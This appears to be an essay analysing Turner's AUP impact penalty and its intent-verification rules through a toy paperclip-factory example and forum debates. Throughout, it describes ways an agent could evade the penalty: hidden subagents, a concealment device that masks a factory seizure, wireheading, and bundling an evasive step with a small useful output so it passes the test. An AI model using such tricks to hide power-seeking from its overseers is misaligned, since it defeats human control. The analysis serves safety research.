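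Turner described this as "riding the optimal plan until it becomes too impactful". At each step the agent can either take the unconstrained optimizer's action or do nothing. The AUP penalty still applies, so the agent stops following the optimizer once the penalty for the next part of the plan would exceed that part's contribution to the goal.

Suppose that creating Armstrong's hidden subagent counts as a single action. The subagent pursues $u_A$ very effectively, so creating it passes the strict-improvement rule. It fails the greedy rule because, as Turner pointed out to Armstrong, the agent could do even better by taking over the world directly, without wasting resources on the features that hide the takeover. The direct takeover passes the greedy rule, but it has none of those features, so it incurs the full AUP penalty, which is large enough to deter the agent. Turner added that it doesn't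 make much sense to work with actions this large.

Turner thought it quite likely that some rule of this kind would fully overcome the bad incentives by "penalizing strange things that normal $u_A$-maximizers wouldn't do". The post listed as an open question whether the strict-improvement rule was enough or designers needed a stricter one.

Under the greedy rule, the agent can stop, but it can't pursue its goal by a less harmful route, so the rule is useful only if the optimal plan begins with steps that people would accept. Turner thought it might, because an optimizer that still has little power could begin by pleasing people with the work they asked for. The agent could follow the plan through that stage, stop before it gained any power, and perhaps repeat the good part. ofer objected that the agent can't follow the optimal plan for even one step if it begins with an unsafe grab for power.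 Turner agreed that this was possible and described the whole suggestion as speculative.

### The rules in a paperclip factory

The two rules differ in the following example, which is not Turner's. An agent has an epoch of 10 steps, and its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It can make one paperclip by hand in one step, or it can spend three steps seizing a factory and then make 10 paperclips in each step it runs the factory. The best plan is to seize the factory immediately and run it for the remaining seven steps, making 70 paperclips. Dividing every total by 70 puts the goal on its usual scale from 0 to 1 without changing any of the comparisons.

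The agent can also spend the first step building a concealment device, which makes no paperclips but would hide most of the seizure's effects from the AUP calculation. To apply the rules, we suppose that the unconstrained optimizer takes over for the last nine steps. It would seize the factory whichever action the agent took first.

| First action | The next nine steps | Attainable total | Strict-improvement rule | Greedy rule |
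|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 3 steps of seizure, 6 of production | 60 | Allows | Allows |
| Make one paperclip by hand | 3 steps of seizure, 6 of production | 61 | Allows | Flags |
| Start seizing the factory | 2 steps of seizure, 7 of production | 70 | Allows | Allows |
| Build the concealment device | 3 steps of seizure, 6 of production | 60 | Flags | Flags |

The device ties with inaction because each uses up one step and produces nothing. The rule therefore has to require a strict improvement, since a rule that flagged only actions worse than inaction would let the device pass. The handmade paperclip passes by one unit, because it adds one paperclip and the optimizer still makes 60 afterwards. Starting the seizure has the highest total, and neither rule stops it.

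Stopping the seizure is the job of the AUP penalty, and the effect of the rules is easier to see with some penalties filled in. Suppose that each handmade paperclip has a scaled penalty of 0.01, and that seizing and running the factory has a total penalty of 1.2. Building the device has a penalty of 0.1 and cuts the factory's penalty to 0.2. The scores for five plans are then:

| Plan | Paperclips | AUP penalty only | With the strict-improvement rule | With the greedy rule |
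|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Make paperclips by hand for all 10 steps | 10 | 0.04 | 0.04 | −7.03 |
| Seize the factory and run it | 70 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Build the device, then seize the factory and run it | 60 | 0.56 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| Wait 7 steps, then make paperclips by hand | 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With the AUP penalty alone, the seizure scores less than inaction, as the designer intended. But the agent can give up 10 paperclips to build the device, and the disguised seizure then scores by far the highest. Either rule subtracts 1.01 from that plan's score. Under the strict-improvement rule, the best of these plans is to make 10 paperclips by hand, because making each one passes the test.

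Under the greedy rule, the agent does nothing for seven steps and then makes three paperclips. Through step 7, the rule flags handmade paperclips because the optimizer would be seizing the factory instead. A seizure started on step 7 would finish on step 9 and produce 10 paperclips on step 10, compared with four from working by hand from step 7 onward. From step 8, there is too little time for a seizure to pay off, so working by hand becomes the optimal plan and the rule allows it.

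Turner mentioned that a designer might also allow "near-greedy" actions, but didn't specify how near they should be. On the first step of this example, the handmade paperclip falls 9 short of the best attainable total and the device falls 10 short. To allow the paperclip and still flag the device, the designer would have to set the margin to at least 9 but less than 10. The near-greedy rule would then flag the same actions on that step as the strict-improvement rule.

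## Why honest, limited work can fail the test

When Turner replied that intent verification would catch the hidden subagent, Armstrong asked how it would tell three plans apart: maximizing $u_A$ without restriction, pursuing $u_A$ while honestly keeping impact low, and releasing a subagent that pursues $u_A$ at full strength and hides the effects from the penalty. The test should flag the subagent plan and allow the honest one, but an unconstrained optimizer would follow neither plan.

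Comparing a plan with the optimum can mislead badly, as in the paperclip factory example. Openly seizing the factory yields 70 paperclips, building the concealment device first yields 60, and working honestly by hand yields 10. The disguised takeover is much closer to the optimum than the honest plan because an agent usually gives up some of its goal when it limits its impact, but as little as possible when it uses a good trick.

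On the first step, the greedy rule flags the handmade paperclip as well as the device, so it cannot separate honest restraint from evasion.

### Comparing actions with inaction

Turner answered that the strict-improvement rule compares each action with inaction, not with the optimal plan, and he gave two examples of suboptimal actions that are better than doing nothing.

In the first example, a robot avoids crushing a baby because people might otherwise shut it off. Armstrong replied that avoiding the baby is then the optimal decision, so the example doesn't show a suboptimal action passing the test. The second example, making one paperclip, does show this, because in the factory illustration making a paperclip by hand produces one more paperclip than doing nothing.

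This answers Armstrong's original question, but he later argued that the problem returns if someone divides the honest plan finely enough. Turner expected an agent could usually find "gentle" plans, in which every small action helps the goal. How often such plans exist was an open question, and Turner invited suggestions for relaxing the rule.

### When the optimizer abandons half-finished work

ofer's objection concerns what the unconstrained optimizer would do after taking over. If its next move would be to seize power, it may have no use for the work that the agent has just begun.

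ofer concluded that in such a world the rule allows only two kinds of action. An action can pass because it is part of the seizure. Otherwise, it must begin some piece of work that is worth completing before the seizure, even though the seizure then starts later. Turner didn't see why such work should be uncommon, since there are often more productive things to do than nothing.

Whether the work is worth completing depends on how long it takes. Suppose a job takes $n$ steps and adds $v$ to the goal when it is finished, but is worth nothing before then. If the optimizer finishes the job first, it starts the seizure $n-1$ steps later than it would have after a single step of inaction. If each step of delay costs $d$, the first step of the job passes only if

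$$v > (n-1)\,d.$$

A paperclip that takes one step to make passes the test however many paperclips a delay would lose, because $n-1$ is zero. But suppose that each paperclip takes two steps to make by hand, and the factory can't use half-made ones. Delaying the seizure by a step loses 10 paperclips, so the optimizer would abandon the half-made paperclip and seize the factory. Starting a paperclip on the first step therefore leaves an attainable total of 60, the same as inaction, so the rule flags it.

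If the agent somehow had a half-made paperclip at step 2, the rule would let it finish, because finishing would leave a total of 51, compared with 50 for doing nothing on that step. ofer made the same point using a paperclip that takes five actions to make, where the rule might allow the last action but not the first.

Whether starting a two-step paperclip passes the test depends on how much of the epoch is left. The totals below assume that the agent has made nothing so far.

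| Step | Attainable total after starting a paperclip | Attainable total after inaction | Strict-improvement rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | Flags |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | Flags |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | Flags |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | Flags |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | Flags |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | Flags |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | Allows |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | Flags |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | Allows |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | Flags |

An honest agent could make five of these paperclips in ten steps. Under the strict-improvement rule it makes two, one in steps 7 and 8 and the other in steps 9 and 10. By step 7, a single step of inaction would leave too little time for a seizure to produce more paperclips than making them by hand, so the optimizer would continue by hand.

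In ofer's example, where making a paperclip by hand takes five steps, the agent makes none. It would have to start by step 6 to finish in time, but the rule stops it from starting then because an optimizer that took over after step 6 could still seize the factory and make 10 paperclips in the last step. From step 7 onward, there isn't enough time to finish one by hand.

The rule can't allow ties, because it would then let the concealment device through. Flagging ties has another benefit, which Turner noticed later. If an agent had already built ofer's delay device, the rule would flag all 100 steps of the takeover that followed, since none of them would improve on inaction.

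Exact ties may be rare outside small examples. ofer had suggested that any action that doesn't help with the seizure would leave $Q^{\text{epoch}}$ roughly the same as inaction would. Turner answered that even a small difference counts, and that building the delay device is a strict waste of resources for a $u_A$-maximizer. ofer replied that, by the same reasoning, any action that brings the seizure no closer is plausibly a strict waste too.

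A small change to the factory example shows that either of them could be right. Suppose there is a probability $q$ that, immediately after the first step, the optimizer finds the factory locked and has to work by hand for the remaining nine steps. It can then make five paperclips if one is already half-made, but only four otherwise. Suppose also that the half-made paperclip uses wire that the factory would have turned into $c$ paperclips. Starting it then changes the attainable total by

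$$q - (1-q)\,c.$$

If $c$ is zero, even a tiny chance of a locked factory lets the honest work pass. If the wire is worth a hundredth of a paperclip to the factory, $q$ has to be above roughly 1% for the work to pass. Whether ordinary work passes can therefore depend on how likely a takeover is to fail and how much the takeover would need the materials, neither of which has much to do with whether the agent is honest.

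Honest work can also fail the test when it requires preparation. A finished paperclip counts toward the goal whatever happens next, but a tool, a delivery of wire or a half-made paperclip counts only for what the agent can do with it later. In a later review of *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner restated the idea behind AUP as penalizing an agent for becoming more able to maximize its own goal. Such a penalty discourages preparation that would greatly help an optimizer, while the strict-improvement rule flags preparation that wouldn't help the optimizer at all, so honest work that takes many steps has to rely on preparation that would help an optimizer somewhat, but not greatly.

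### Waiting until the last possible moment

At step 8 in the table, the agent has three steps left and needs two to make a paperclip. The rule flags starting right away because the agent would lose nothing by waiting one step. The factory doesn't affect this flag, since seizing it is no longer worthwhile by then.

A commenter asked Turner whether this would happen generally when the agent knows exactly how its world works and nothing happens by chance. Suppose a task takes three consecutive steps and scores 1 if the agent finishes it within a 10-step epoch, and 0 otherwise. At every step from 1 to 7, the agent can score 1 whether it starts or waits. At step 8, waiting would leave only two steps, so starting improves on inaction and the rule allows it.

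At first, Turner doubted that this was true in general, but expected it if the agent was certain it could do the task later, faced no penalty for waiting, and had a goal that did not depend on timing. The commenter asked for an example of a predictable world where the agent would start earlier. Turner then agreed with the claim for predictable worlds, but did not expect such situations to be common.

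Turner's reply is reasonable for simple tasks, because a little uncertainty breaks the tie. Suppose that after each step there is a 1% chance of a fault that stops the agent for good. If the agent starts the three-step task immediately, it has to survive two of these risks, so its chance of finishing is $0.99^2 \approx 98.0\%$. If it waits one step, it has to survive three, and its chance falls to $0.99^3 \approx 97.0\%$. Starting now is better than waiting, and the rule allows it. A designer could also break the tie by making the goal worth slightly more when achieved sooner.

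But the same uncertainty gives an unconstrained optimizer a reason to protect itself. If it could prevent faults by taking control of the power supply, it might do that before starting the task, and ofer's objection would apply again.

Turner also thought that waiting was harmless if the agent was right that it could safely wait, and that an agent that was wrong would start when it realized its mistake. That works if the agent realizes it early enough. An agent that starts the three-step task at step 8 has no spare time, so one unexpected failure at step 9 would prevent it from finishing.

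The AUP penalty can itself make an agent wait. In one small simulated world in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, an agent had to reach a goal without running over a dog that crossed its route. The long-term penalty for entering the dog's path assumed that the agent would stay there until the end of its plan, so the agent waited until near the end, when that assumed stay would be short. Turner credited another commenter, cousin_it, with raising the related problem that some plans have little impact if the agent completes them but a large impact if it stops partway. An agent may have to contort such a plan to make it acceptable under the penalty.

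The strict-improvement rule can also push honest work toward the end of the epoch, when the penalty covers delayed effects least. Turner suggested that people could commit to switching off any agent that resumed after a long idle period, but wasn't sure how far to trust this. This would at least give the agent a deadline. If people would switch it off for resuming after three idle steps, starting the three-step task would beat inaction at step 3 instead of step 8, though an honest agent would still idle for as long as the commitment allowed.

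### Whether designers can loosen the rule

Turner accepted that intent verification would sometimes flag honest work, but found this encouraging. If it blocks too much, Turner argued, it already stops bad behaviour, which seems to be the harder job, and designers only have to make it a little more lenient.

ofer replied that the same argument would support a filter that works at random. Such a filter draws a number between 0 and 1 and accepts an action only if the number is greater than some threshold $x$. With $x$ set to 1, it blocks every bad action. With $x$ set to 0.9, it accepts a tenth of the bad actions along with a tenth of the good ones. Lowering the threshold makes the filter more lenient, but it never becomes useful. To defend intent verification, ofer said, Turner needed to show that some version blocks the tricks while allowing good actions, and does so at more than a few special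 moments.

Turner called the random filter a "clear strawman". In reply, ofer apologized and said it was meant only to show which part of Turner's argument was unclear, not to suggest that intent verification was comparable to chance. Turner then restated the disagreement, saying that there were certainly some false positives, but that this didn't mean the central idea was wrong or unfixable.

Another commenter agreed with ofer's logic. If people know only that a safety measure blocks all bad behaviour, all the difficulty may still lie in making it lenient enough. The commenter granted that people knew more than that about AUP, but didn't find it obvious that AUP could become useful without also allowing bad behaviour. Turner thought AUP seemed to allow at least one way of doing every task, and that the next job was to allow more ways.

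ofer's argument is stronger on this point. The strict-improvement rule isn't random, and it does distinguish a one-step paperclip from the concealment device. But on the first step, a two-step paperclip has exactly the same attainable total as the device, so any rule based only on this total must allow both or flag both, whatever its threshold. And if working by hand is the only method people would accept, the agent has no acceptable way to make the five-step paperclip while the rule applies.

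A designer could instead change who takes over after the action. The next table compares three successors, using two-step paperclips and the penalties from the earlier factory example. The first is the unconstrained optimizer. The second is an agent that maximizes $u_A$ minus the AUP penalty, with no comparison test. The third is an optimizer that has no penalty but cannot seize the factory. Each figure is the number of paperclips made by the end of the epoch.

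| First action | Unconstrained optimizer takes over | Penalized agent takes over | Optimizer that can't seize the factory takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 60 | 50 | 4 |
| Start a two-step paperclip | 60 | 50 | 5 |
| Build the concealment device | 60 | 60 | 4 |

Letting the penalized agent take over makes the test worse, because that agent spends a step building the device before seizing the factory if it doesn't already have one. Building the device on the first step saves that time, so it passes the rule, while honestly making a paperclip still scores the same as doing nothing. The test therefore requires a successor with no penalty to evade.

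The test gives the right verdicts with the third successor. This successor would work by hand, so it can use a half-made paperclip but has no use for a device that hides a seizure. However, someone has to specify which plans the successor may not follow. In this example the only forbidden plan is seizing one factory. In a more complex world, the designer would need a reliable account of which ways of gaining power are unacceptable, and the AUP penalty was supposed to make that unnecessary. The designer can't use the penalty to exclude those plans either, because the device would lower the penalty for the seizure enough to bring it within the limit.

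This is an instance of a broader doubt about impact penalties that Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised in the comments. Shah thought it would be hard for any such penalty to be objective (independent of human values), prevent every catastrophe, and still let the agent do something useful. Shah gave the example of a penalty of 1.01 for everything except inaction. It satisfies nearly all the requirements Turner had listed for a good impact measure, but the agent never acts.

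Shah also noticed that AUP's ban on actions expected to increase the impact unit might block far too much. Many small actions will raise or lower the unit slightly, and Shah expected the ban to rule out about half of them by default. Turner called this "a great point" but didn't think it would be too hard to relax AUP in some ways while keeping it safe.

Shah suggested a harder case, the goal "design an elder-care robot". Shah tentatively claimed that an AUP agent either couldn't achieve this with little impact or would have to be so permissive that it would carry out a catastrophic plan for some other goal. Shah would have withdrawn the claim if intent verification and the agent's incentive to avoid disapproval had strong effects, but would then have regarded AUP as a way of learning human values, not as an impact measure.

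Turner warned against concluding that something is impossible because nobody yet knows how to do it. One person had worked on AUP for two months, and Turner doubted having spent more than five minutes thinking seriously about how to relax it. Shah acknowledged that the general claim was unproven, and restated it as a challenge for anyone proposing an impact measure to explain why the argument doesn't apply to their measure.

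Victoria Krakovna, who helped develop relative reachability, later agreed with Shah in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) that an impact measure probably can't be useful without taking human values into account. Krakovna mentioned Armstrong's example of a bucket of water, in which judging the agent's effect requires some knowledge of what people want. These points count against Turner's assumption that loosening the comparison test is the easy part, though they don't prove that designers can't loosen it.

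### Following only the start of the optimal plan

ofer's objection to Turner's fallback, in which the agent repeats only the harmless start of the optimal plan, applies directly to the factory, where that plan starts with the seizure.

Turner answered that the agent could already take these actions before the rule restricted it to the optimal action or inaction. This is a fair defence of the rule's safety, because removing options doesn't give the agent any new way to cause harm. It doesn't show that the remaining options are useful. Turner thought an agent might or might not be able to stop early enough to deliver the good behaviour before completing any step toward power.

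ofer had a second doubt, about how the agent would repeat the good part. Suppose that a handmade paperclip takes one step again, and that the factory's owner will hand over the keys after seeing the agent make three of them. There is no other way in. The unconstrained optimizer now begins by making three paperclips, and the greedy rule allows the agent to do the same. From step 4 onward, the optimizer would use the keys to run the factory, so the rule flags any further work by hand. If the penalty for running the factory is large enough, the agent does nothing for the remaining seven steps.

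Starting a new epoch would not bring back the optimal plan's harmless first steps, because the agent would still have the keys and the plan would now begin inside the factory. To get three more paperclips, someone would have to take back the keys and persuade the owner to demand the same proof again.

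## How dividing or redescribing an action changes the verdict

Turner's rules apply to one action at a time, so someone first has to decide what counts as one action. In the formal setup, the agent chooses a single action from a list at every time step. But De Asis and Sutton (2024) point out in *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* that physical systems are continuous in time, so anyone who controls one digitally has to choose how long a step lasts. A designer could treat a robot's trip across a room as one action, twenty strides or several thousand motor commands. This choice, called granularity, can change the test's verdict on the same trip.

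### Errands that include an evasive step

Turner gives "go to the store and buy food" as an example of a coarse action. Suppose the robot also stops on the way home to buy parts for a device that will hide its later effects from the penalty. A program that treats the errand as one action only compares a house with food to a house without it, so the errand passes.

In the 10-step paperclip factory example, suppose the agent can also make a large paperclip, which takes two steps by hand but still counts as one paperclip. The table applies the strict-improvement rule to the first two steps, treating them either as separate actions or as a single action. After two steps of inaction, the attainable total would be 50.

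| First two steps | Verdict on separate steps | Attainable total after both | Verdict on a single action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a small paperclip, then build the concealment device | Flags the device | 51 | Allows |
| Make a large paperclip | Flags the first half | 51 | Allows |
| Build the concealment device, then do nothing | Flags the device | 50 | Flags |
| Begin seizing the factory | Allows both | 70 | Allows |

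The larger unit helps honest work, because the rule no longer evaluates the large paperclip while it is half-made and useless. But it also permits the concealment device, since one small paperclip is enough to make the combined action better than doing nothing. Both combinations leave a total of 51, so no threshold on the total could separate them. Even larger units allow more evasion. With five-step actions, an agent could spend four steps on concealment and still pass by making a single paperclip, because the total would be 21, compared with 20 for inaction.

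The greedy rule, Turner's suggestion for coarse actions, would flag the shopping trip with the extra stop if the list of available actions included a quicker trip without it. If the only shopping trip on the list includes the stop, that trip may be the best available action, in which case the rule would allow it. The verdict therefore depends on which actions are listed, and an agent that composes its own high-level actions could avoid being flagged by leaving out the quicker trip.

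### Dividing honest work until it fails

Armstrong objected that any action that falls short of the optimum can be roughly split into a part that raises $u_A$ and a part that lowers it. For example, if a robot fetching coffee steps around a baby, walking toward the kitchen serves its goal, while the sidestep slows it down. He concluded that every suboptimal plan, divided finely enough, includes actions that lower $u_A$. The test would then flag a genuinely low-impact plan as well as the hidden subagent.

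If the test compares actions with the optimum, Armstrong is right, and the steps don't have to be small. In a predictable world, the attainable total starts at the optimum and can never rise, because the calculation already assumes the best possible choices. A plan that ends with less must therefore lower the attainable total in at least one step. For example, when an agent makes 10 paperclips by hand, the attainable total starts at 70, falls by 9 on each of the first six steps and by 6 on the seventh, and then stays at 10.

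The same reasoning makes the greedy rule fairly insensitive to how finely an action is divided, because in a predictable world a long action is optimal only if each of its parts is. Inaction is an exception, since the rule always allows it by itself, even though it can make a longer action suboptimal. This doesn't help honest agents much, because the rule flags most of their work however finely it is divided.

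Armstrong's argument is less complete when the baseline is inaction. Making a paperclip by hand on the first step lowers the attainable total by 9, but doing nothing lowers it by 10, so making the paperclip passes.

Dividing actions more finely can remove this advantage. If a designer cuts every step in half, a small paperclip takes two actions, and starting one right away fails for the same reason that starting a two-step paperclip did. The optimizer would abandon it, leaving a total of 65, the same as after half a step of inaction.

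The factory and the agent's hands are the same as before, but the agent can now make only three paperclips instead of ten, all in the last three steps.

The earlier condition for a job that is worth $v$ only when finished can be rewritten to show the effect of division. Let $T$ be the time the job takes, and let $D$ be what the optimizer loses for each unit of time by which it delays its own plan. If the designer divides the job into $n$ equal actions, the first one passes only if

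$$v > \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right) T D.$$

When $n$ is 1, the right-hand side is zero and any useful job passes. As $n$ grows, the right-hand side approaches $TD$, which is everything the optimizer would lose by doing the job first. For the small paperclip, $v$ is 1 and $TD$ is 10. A job worth 7 that took the same time would pass if divided into two parts, where the threshold is 5, but fail if divided into four, where the threshold is 7.5.

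Dividing an action very finely therefore makes the rule's verdict consistent but severe. As ofer described, the rule then allows such a job only if the optimizer would finish it first.

Armstrong's argument doesn't cover every suboptimal plan when the baseline is inaction, because some honest work passes however finely it is divided. If a robot has to hold a spring-loaded tap open to fill a tank, every instant of holding adds water that letting go would not. But the robot first has to reach for the tap, and that movement adds no water by itself.

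### The paperclip machine

Armstrong illustrated the objection with a short exchange between an agent and a machine. The machine asks how many paperclips to make, and the agent enters 1. The machine then asks whether the agent is sure it doesn't want any more, and the agent answers "Y". Armstrong considered this answer clearly suboptimal for making paperclips.

In a second version, the machine asks whether the agent is sure it doesn't want to be wireheaded to avoid the penalty, and the agent again answers "Y". Taken literally, that means the agent declines the offer. But Armstrong meant it as an example of wireheading, so the argument only works if "Y" means the agent accepts the machine's help.

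The first "Y" is honest restraint and the second is evasion. To compare them, we need to know what each answer does and what happens if the agent says nothing, but Armstrong didn't specify either. Suppose the machine can make up to 100 paperclips but accepts only one order. Confirming the order for one paperclip uses up that only order. Accepting help with the penalty uses wire that would have made one paperclip, but the machine can still accept an order.

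| Meaning of "Y" | If the agent doesn't answer | Attainable total after "Y" | After inaction | Inaction baseline | Optimum baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No more paperclips | The machine waits | 1 | 100 | Flags | Flags |
| No more paperclips | The machine cancels the order and shuts down | 1 | 0 | Allows | Flags |
| Help me avoid the penalty | The machine waits | 99 | 100 | Flags | Flags |

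The best available total is 100 in every row, because the agent could answer "N" and order 100 paperclips. Both kinds of "Y" fail when compared with that total, and the honest "Y" falls much further short than the evasive one.

The inaction baseline separates them only if staying silent would cancel the order. If the machine keeps waiting for an answer, an optimizer that took over after a moment of silence could still order 100 paperclips, so confirming the order for one looks like a waste. Turner's point that one paperclip is better than nothing applies only when staying silent would yield no paperclips.

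Armstrong admitted that the two examples seemed "a bit silly" and offered to help work out what distinguished them. He also gave a less artificial example, in which an agent gives a paperclip machine only enough energy to make one paperclip. If the agent leaves the remaining energy where it is, there may be no separate action to flag. If it has to limit the machine, setting the limit is an action that makes fewer paperclips possible. The public exchange ends with Turner and Armstrong agreeing to continue in private.

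### Describing the same behaviour differently

Armstrong also remarked that someone could replace a policy or its environment with an equivalent one and look for suboptimal actions there. The first two rows of the paperclip machine table are an example. In both, the agent enters 1, answers "Y" and gets one paperclip. The machines differ only in what they do if the agent doesn't answer, which never happens, but the verdicts under the inaction baseline are opposite.

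Renaming actions is usually harmless. Armstrong raised this question for the AUP penalty with a scrambler that rearranges an agent's actions before they reach the outside world, and compared it to translating the actions into another language. Turner replied that the scrambler would have almost no penalty if it swapped only the other actions and left "do nothing" alone. Renaming is also usually harmless under the strict-improvement rule, which compares the consequences of an action with those of inaction, regardless of what the action is called, but the choice of which behaviour counts as inaction matters a great deal.

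In one example, a robot arm is holding up a shutter in front of a camera. The penalty calculation relies on the camera, and the shutter doesn't affect how many paperclips the robot makes. If the arm goes limp, the shutter falls and blocks the view.

Suppose the arm's controller accepts motor forces as commands, and inaction means zero force. Going limp is then inaction, so the rule allows it. Holding the shutter up takes a constant force that makes no extra paperclips, so the rule flags it. If the controller instead accepts positions, and inaction means staying in the current position, then holding the shutter up is inaction and going limp is the action that the rule flags. The arm falls the same way under both controllers, but the verdicts are reversed.

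One commenter told Turner that nobody had solved the problem of working out which action people would consider the default. Turner answered that designers just specify a standby action. This gives the program a definite rule, but in the shutter example it also determines whether the robot may block the camera. An engineer could easily choose the standby action for reasons unrelated to the penalty.

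### Whether a fixed unit would settle the matter

Designers could choose one unit in advance, such as a motor command or a hundredth of a second, and describe every action only in that unit. Two programs that used the same unit, the same definition of inaction and the same model of the world would then always reach the same verdict. An agent could no longer hide an evasive step by grouping it with a useful one as a single action.

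However, using a very small unit counts against honest work, because a single motor command rarely finishes anything. As steps get shorter, each action also has less effect on what the agent can achieve later, so the gap between acting and doing nothing shrinks toward zero. If the tap fills the tank at one litre per second, holding it open for a hundredth of a second adds only 10 millilitres. A small error in estimating either total could then determine the verdict.

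A fixed unit also doesn't limit what one command can set in motion. Turner had earlier described a device that automates the conveyor belt trick. At the press of a button, it rescues the vase and later puts it back. Pressing the button helps the goal, so the strict-improvement rule allows it even if the unit is one movement of a finger.

The rule could still catch the agent while it was building the device if some steps served only to put the vase back. But if one rotating arm lifts the vase off and returns it as the arm keeps turning, the agent may never take a step that serves only to return the vase.

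Turner proposed something similar to solve another problem. A commenter described a car that leaves a narrow tunnel and reaches an intersection, where the penalty might make it stop. Turner replied that an agent with the goal of driving someone would probably build a self-driving car that it could start with one action. Another commenter called the idea clever but objected that it made the penalty much less granular, so it would be harder to tell which part of the journey caused an effect.

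In reply, Turner suggested that driving someone somewhere in the normal way was in effect one kind of action, and that the usual AUP penalty was too harsh on it. Intent verification seemed to rule out bad behaviour here, but Turner agreed that such discrepancies should "give us pause". The reply relies on intent verification in a case where a single action starts a long sequence of events, which leaves the strict-improvement rule with the least to check.

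### Making the penalty independent of the division

Granularity affects the AUP penalty too, but in a more predictable way. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner showed that dividing actions more finely can never lower the penalty. Suppose an action has two parts. For some goal in the penalty set, let $Q_0$ be the attainable utility if the agent does neither part, $Q_1$ if it does only the first, and $Q_2$ if it does both. The triangle inequality gives

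$$|Q_0 - Q_2| \le |Q_0 - Q_1| + |Q_1 - Q_2|.$$

The left side is the change when the program treats both parts as one action, and the right side is the sum of the changes when it treats them separately. The same holds for every goal, so it holds for the weighted total. The small reference action that defines the impact unit remains a single action, so splitting the action can't lower the scaled penalty either.

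For example, suppose an agent borrows a master key and then puts it back. Having the key raises the attainable utility of some goal from 0.5 to 0.7, and returning it lowers that utility to 0.5 again. Counted as one action, this adds nothing to the penalty, but counted as two, it adds 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 before weighting. If attainable utility only rises or only falls, dividing the action doesn't affect the total change.

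Turner offered this result to address the worry that most granularities would make the penalty too lenient. It assumes that the goals stay the same and does not account for changes in how the actions are represented, so it applies to dividing an action but not to a redescription like the one in the shutter example.

The drawback is that the penalty can keep growing. Turner expected most actions to shift the probability of shutdown slightly, if only because the agent's model is uncertain. In the shutdown example, a shift of five percentage points had a scaled penalty of 0.1, so a shift of a tenth of a point would add 0.002. If every action caused a shift of that size, 500 actions would add up to a penalty of 1, enough to cancel the value of complete success. Dividing the same plan into twice as many actions would double the total penalty, unless the shifts also became smaller.

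Some people suggested to Turner that the penalty shouldn't depend on granularity. Turner found this intuitive but wasn't sure it was necessary, given intent verification and the result that finer division never lowers the penalty. Turner rejected the option of penalizing only the overall difference made by a complete plan, because the agent could evaluate the same plan differently once it was partway through. This penalty would also treat borrowing and returning the key as no change, and so bring back the incentive to cancel effects afterwards.

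Turner later tentatively reported, in a comment on the post, a new version of the long-term penalty that seemed to give the same result however someone divided the actions. It would also remove the noise from small changes in the probability of shutdown, and might suggest what to do when time has no natural steps.

This version does not seem to have been published. In December 2018, *Penalizing Impact via Attainable Utility Preservation* still listed solutions concerning "time ontologies" and certain sources of noise as posts Turner planned to write. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) again calculates a penalty for each action against a baseline. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes AUP the same way, and proposes adjusting a penalty's weight while the system runs to control how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. This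 adjustment might compensate for a penalty that had become too large or too small overall, but it wouldn't help a designer decide where one action ends and the next begins.

The comparison test's verdict would depend on how an action is divided even if the penalty did not. A penalty is a quantity, so a designer can look for a formula in which the parts always add up to the same total, but the strict-improvement rule gives a separate yes or no for each action. The first half of a large paperclip improves on inaction by zero and the second half by one. These add up to the improvement from the whole, yet the rule flags the first half and allows the whole. The rule uses only $u_A$, so a new penalty formula wouldn't change any of these numbers.

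A designer could try to make the test additive too, by adding up how much each action helps or hurts the goal and judging only the total. The paperclip would then pass under either division, but so would the errand with the extra stop, because the food would make up for the time spent buying parts.

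## Evasive actions that also help the goal a little

The strict-improvement rule accepts any gain over inaction, however small, so an agent can get an evasive action past the rule by making the action help the goal slightly.

In the paperclip factory example, the rule flags the concealment device because building it leads to the same total as inaction, 60 paperclips. Suppose the agent redesigns the device so that the press stroke that cuts its casing from a sheet of steel also bends the offcut into a paperclip. The agent now has one paperclip, and an optimizer that took over could still make 60 more. The total is 61, the same as if the agent had simply made one paperclip by hand, so the rule allows both actions.

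Dividing the work more finely doesn't help here, although it did for the errand that included an extra stop. One stroke of the press makes both the casing and the paperclip, so there is no separate evasive step to find.

The agent has a strong reason to redesign the device. The extra paperclip adds only 1/70, or about 0.014, to its score on the goal, but it removes the penalty of 1.01 for failing the test. If the other penalties stay the same (0.1 for the device and 0.2 for the disguised seizure), building the device and then seizing the factory scores 61/70 − 0.3 = 0.57, compared with 0.04 for working by hand for the whole epoch. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of an extra paperclip would be enough to pass the test, because the rule counts any improvement.

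The greedy rule still flags the redesigned device, but it flags the handmade paperclip too.

### Requiring a larger or cheaper benefit

The simplest repair is to require a minimum gain over inaction. The device and the handmade paperclip each gain one paperclip, so any minimum allows both or flags both. With a minimum of five, the only useful action left on the first step is to start seizing the factory, which gains 10. Raising the minimum thus rules out modest work first and leaves the actions the AUP penalty is supposed to discourage. The agent can also choose the size of the by-product. If the press made two paperclips, a minimum of two would allow the device and flag the handmade paperclip.

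A designer could instead measure the gain per unit of resources. Both actions take one step, so time doesn't distinguish them, but materials might. If a handmade paperclip uses one gram of metal and the device uses 20, the device gains only 0.05 paperclips per gram. A minimum of 0.5 would classify both actions correctly. This works as long as concealment uses a lot of resources. If the agent can hide the seizure with a few lines of code, it can run them while bending an ordinary paperclip and use almost no extra resources.

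The AUP penalty is meant to cover effects of every kind, but it is an unreliable basis for comparing plans because the agent is manipulating it. Working by hand yields 10 paperclips for a total penalty of 0.1, or 100 paperclips per unit of penalty. Openly seizing the factory yields about 58 per unit, and the disguised seizure yields about 203, so this measure would rank the disguised seizure first.

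Comparing each action with others of similar or lower impact works better, at least at first. Suppose a rule flags an action if some other action would leave the goal at least as attainable with a smaller penalty. The device leaves a total of 61 with a penalty of 0.1, and the handmade paperclip leaves the same total with a penalty of 0.01. The rule flags the device and allows the paperclip, as the designer wants.

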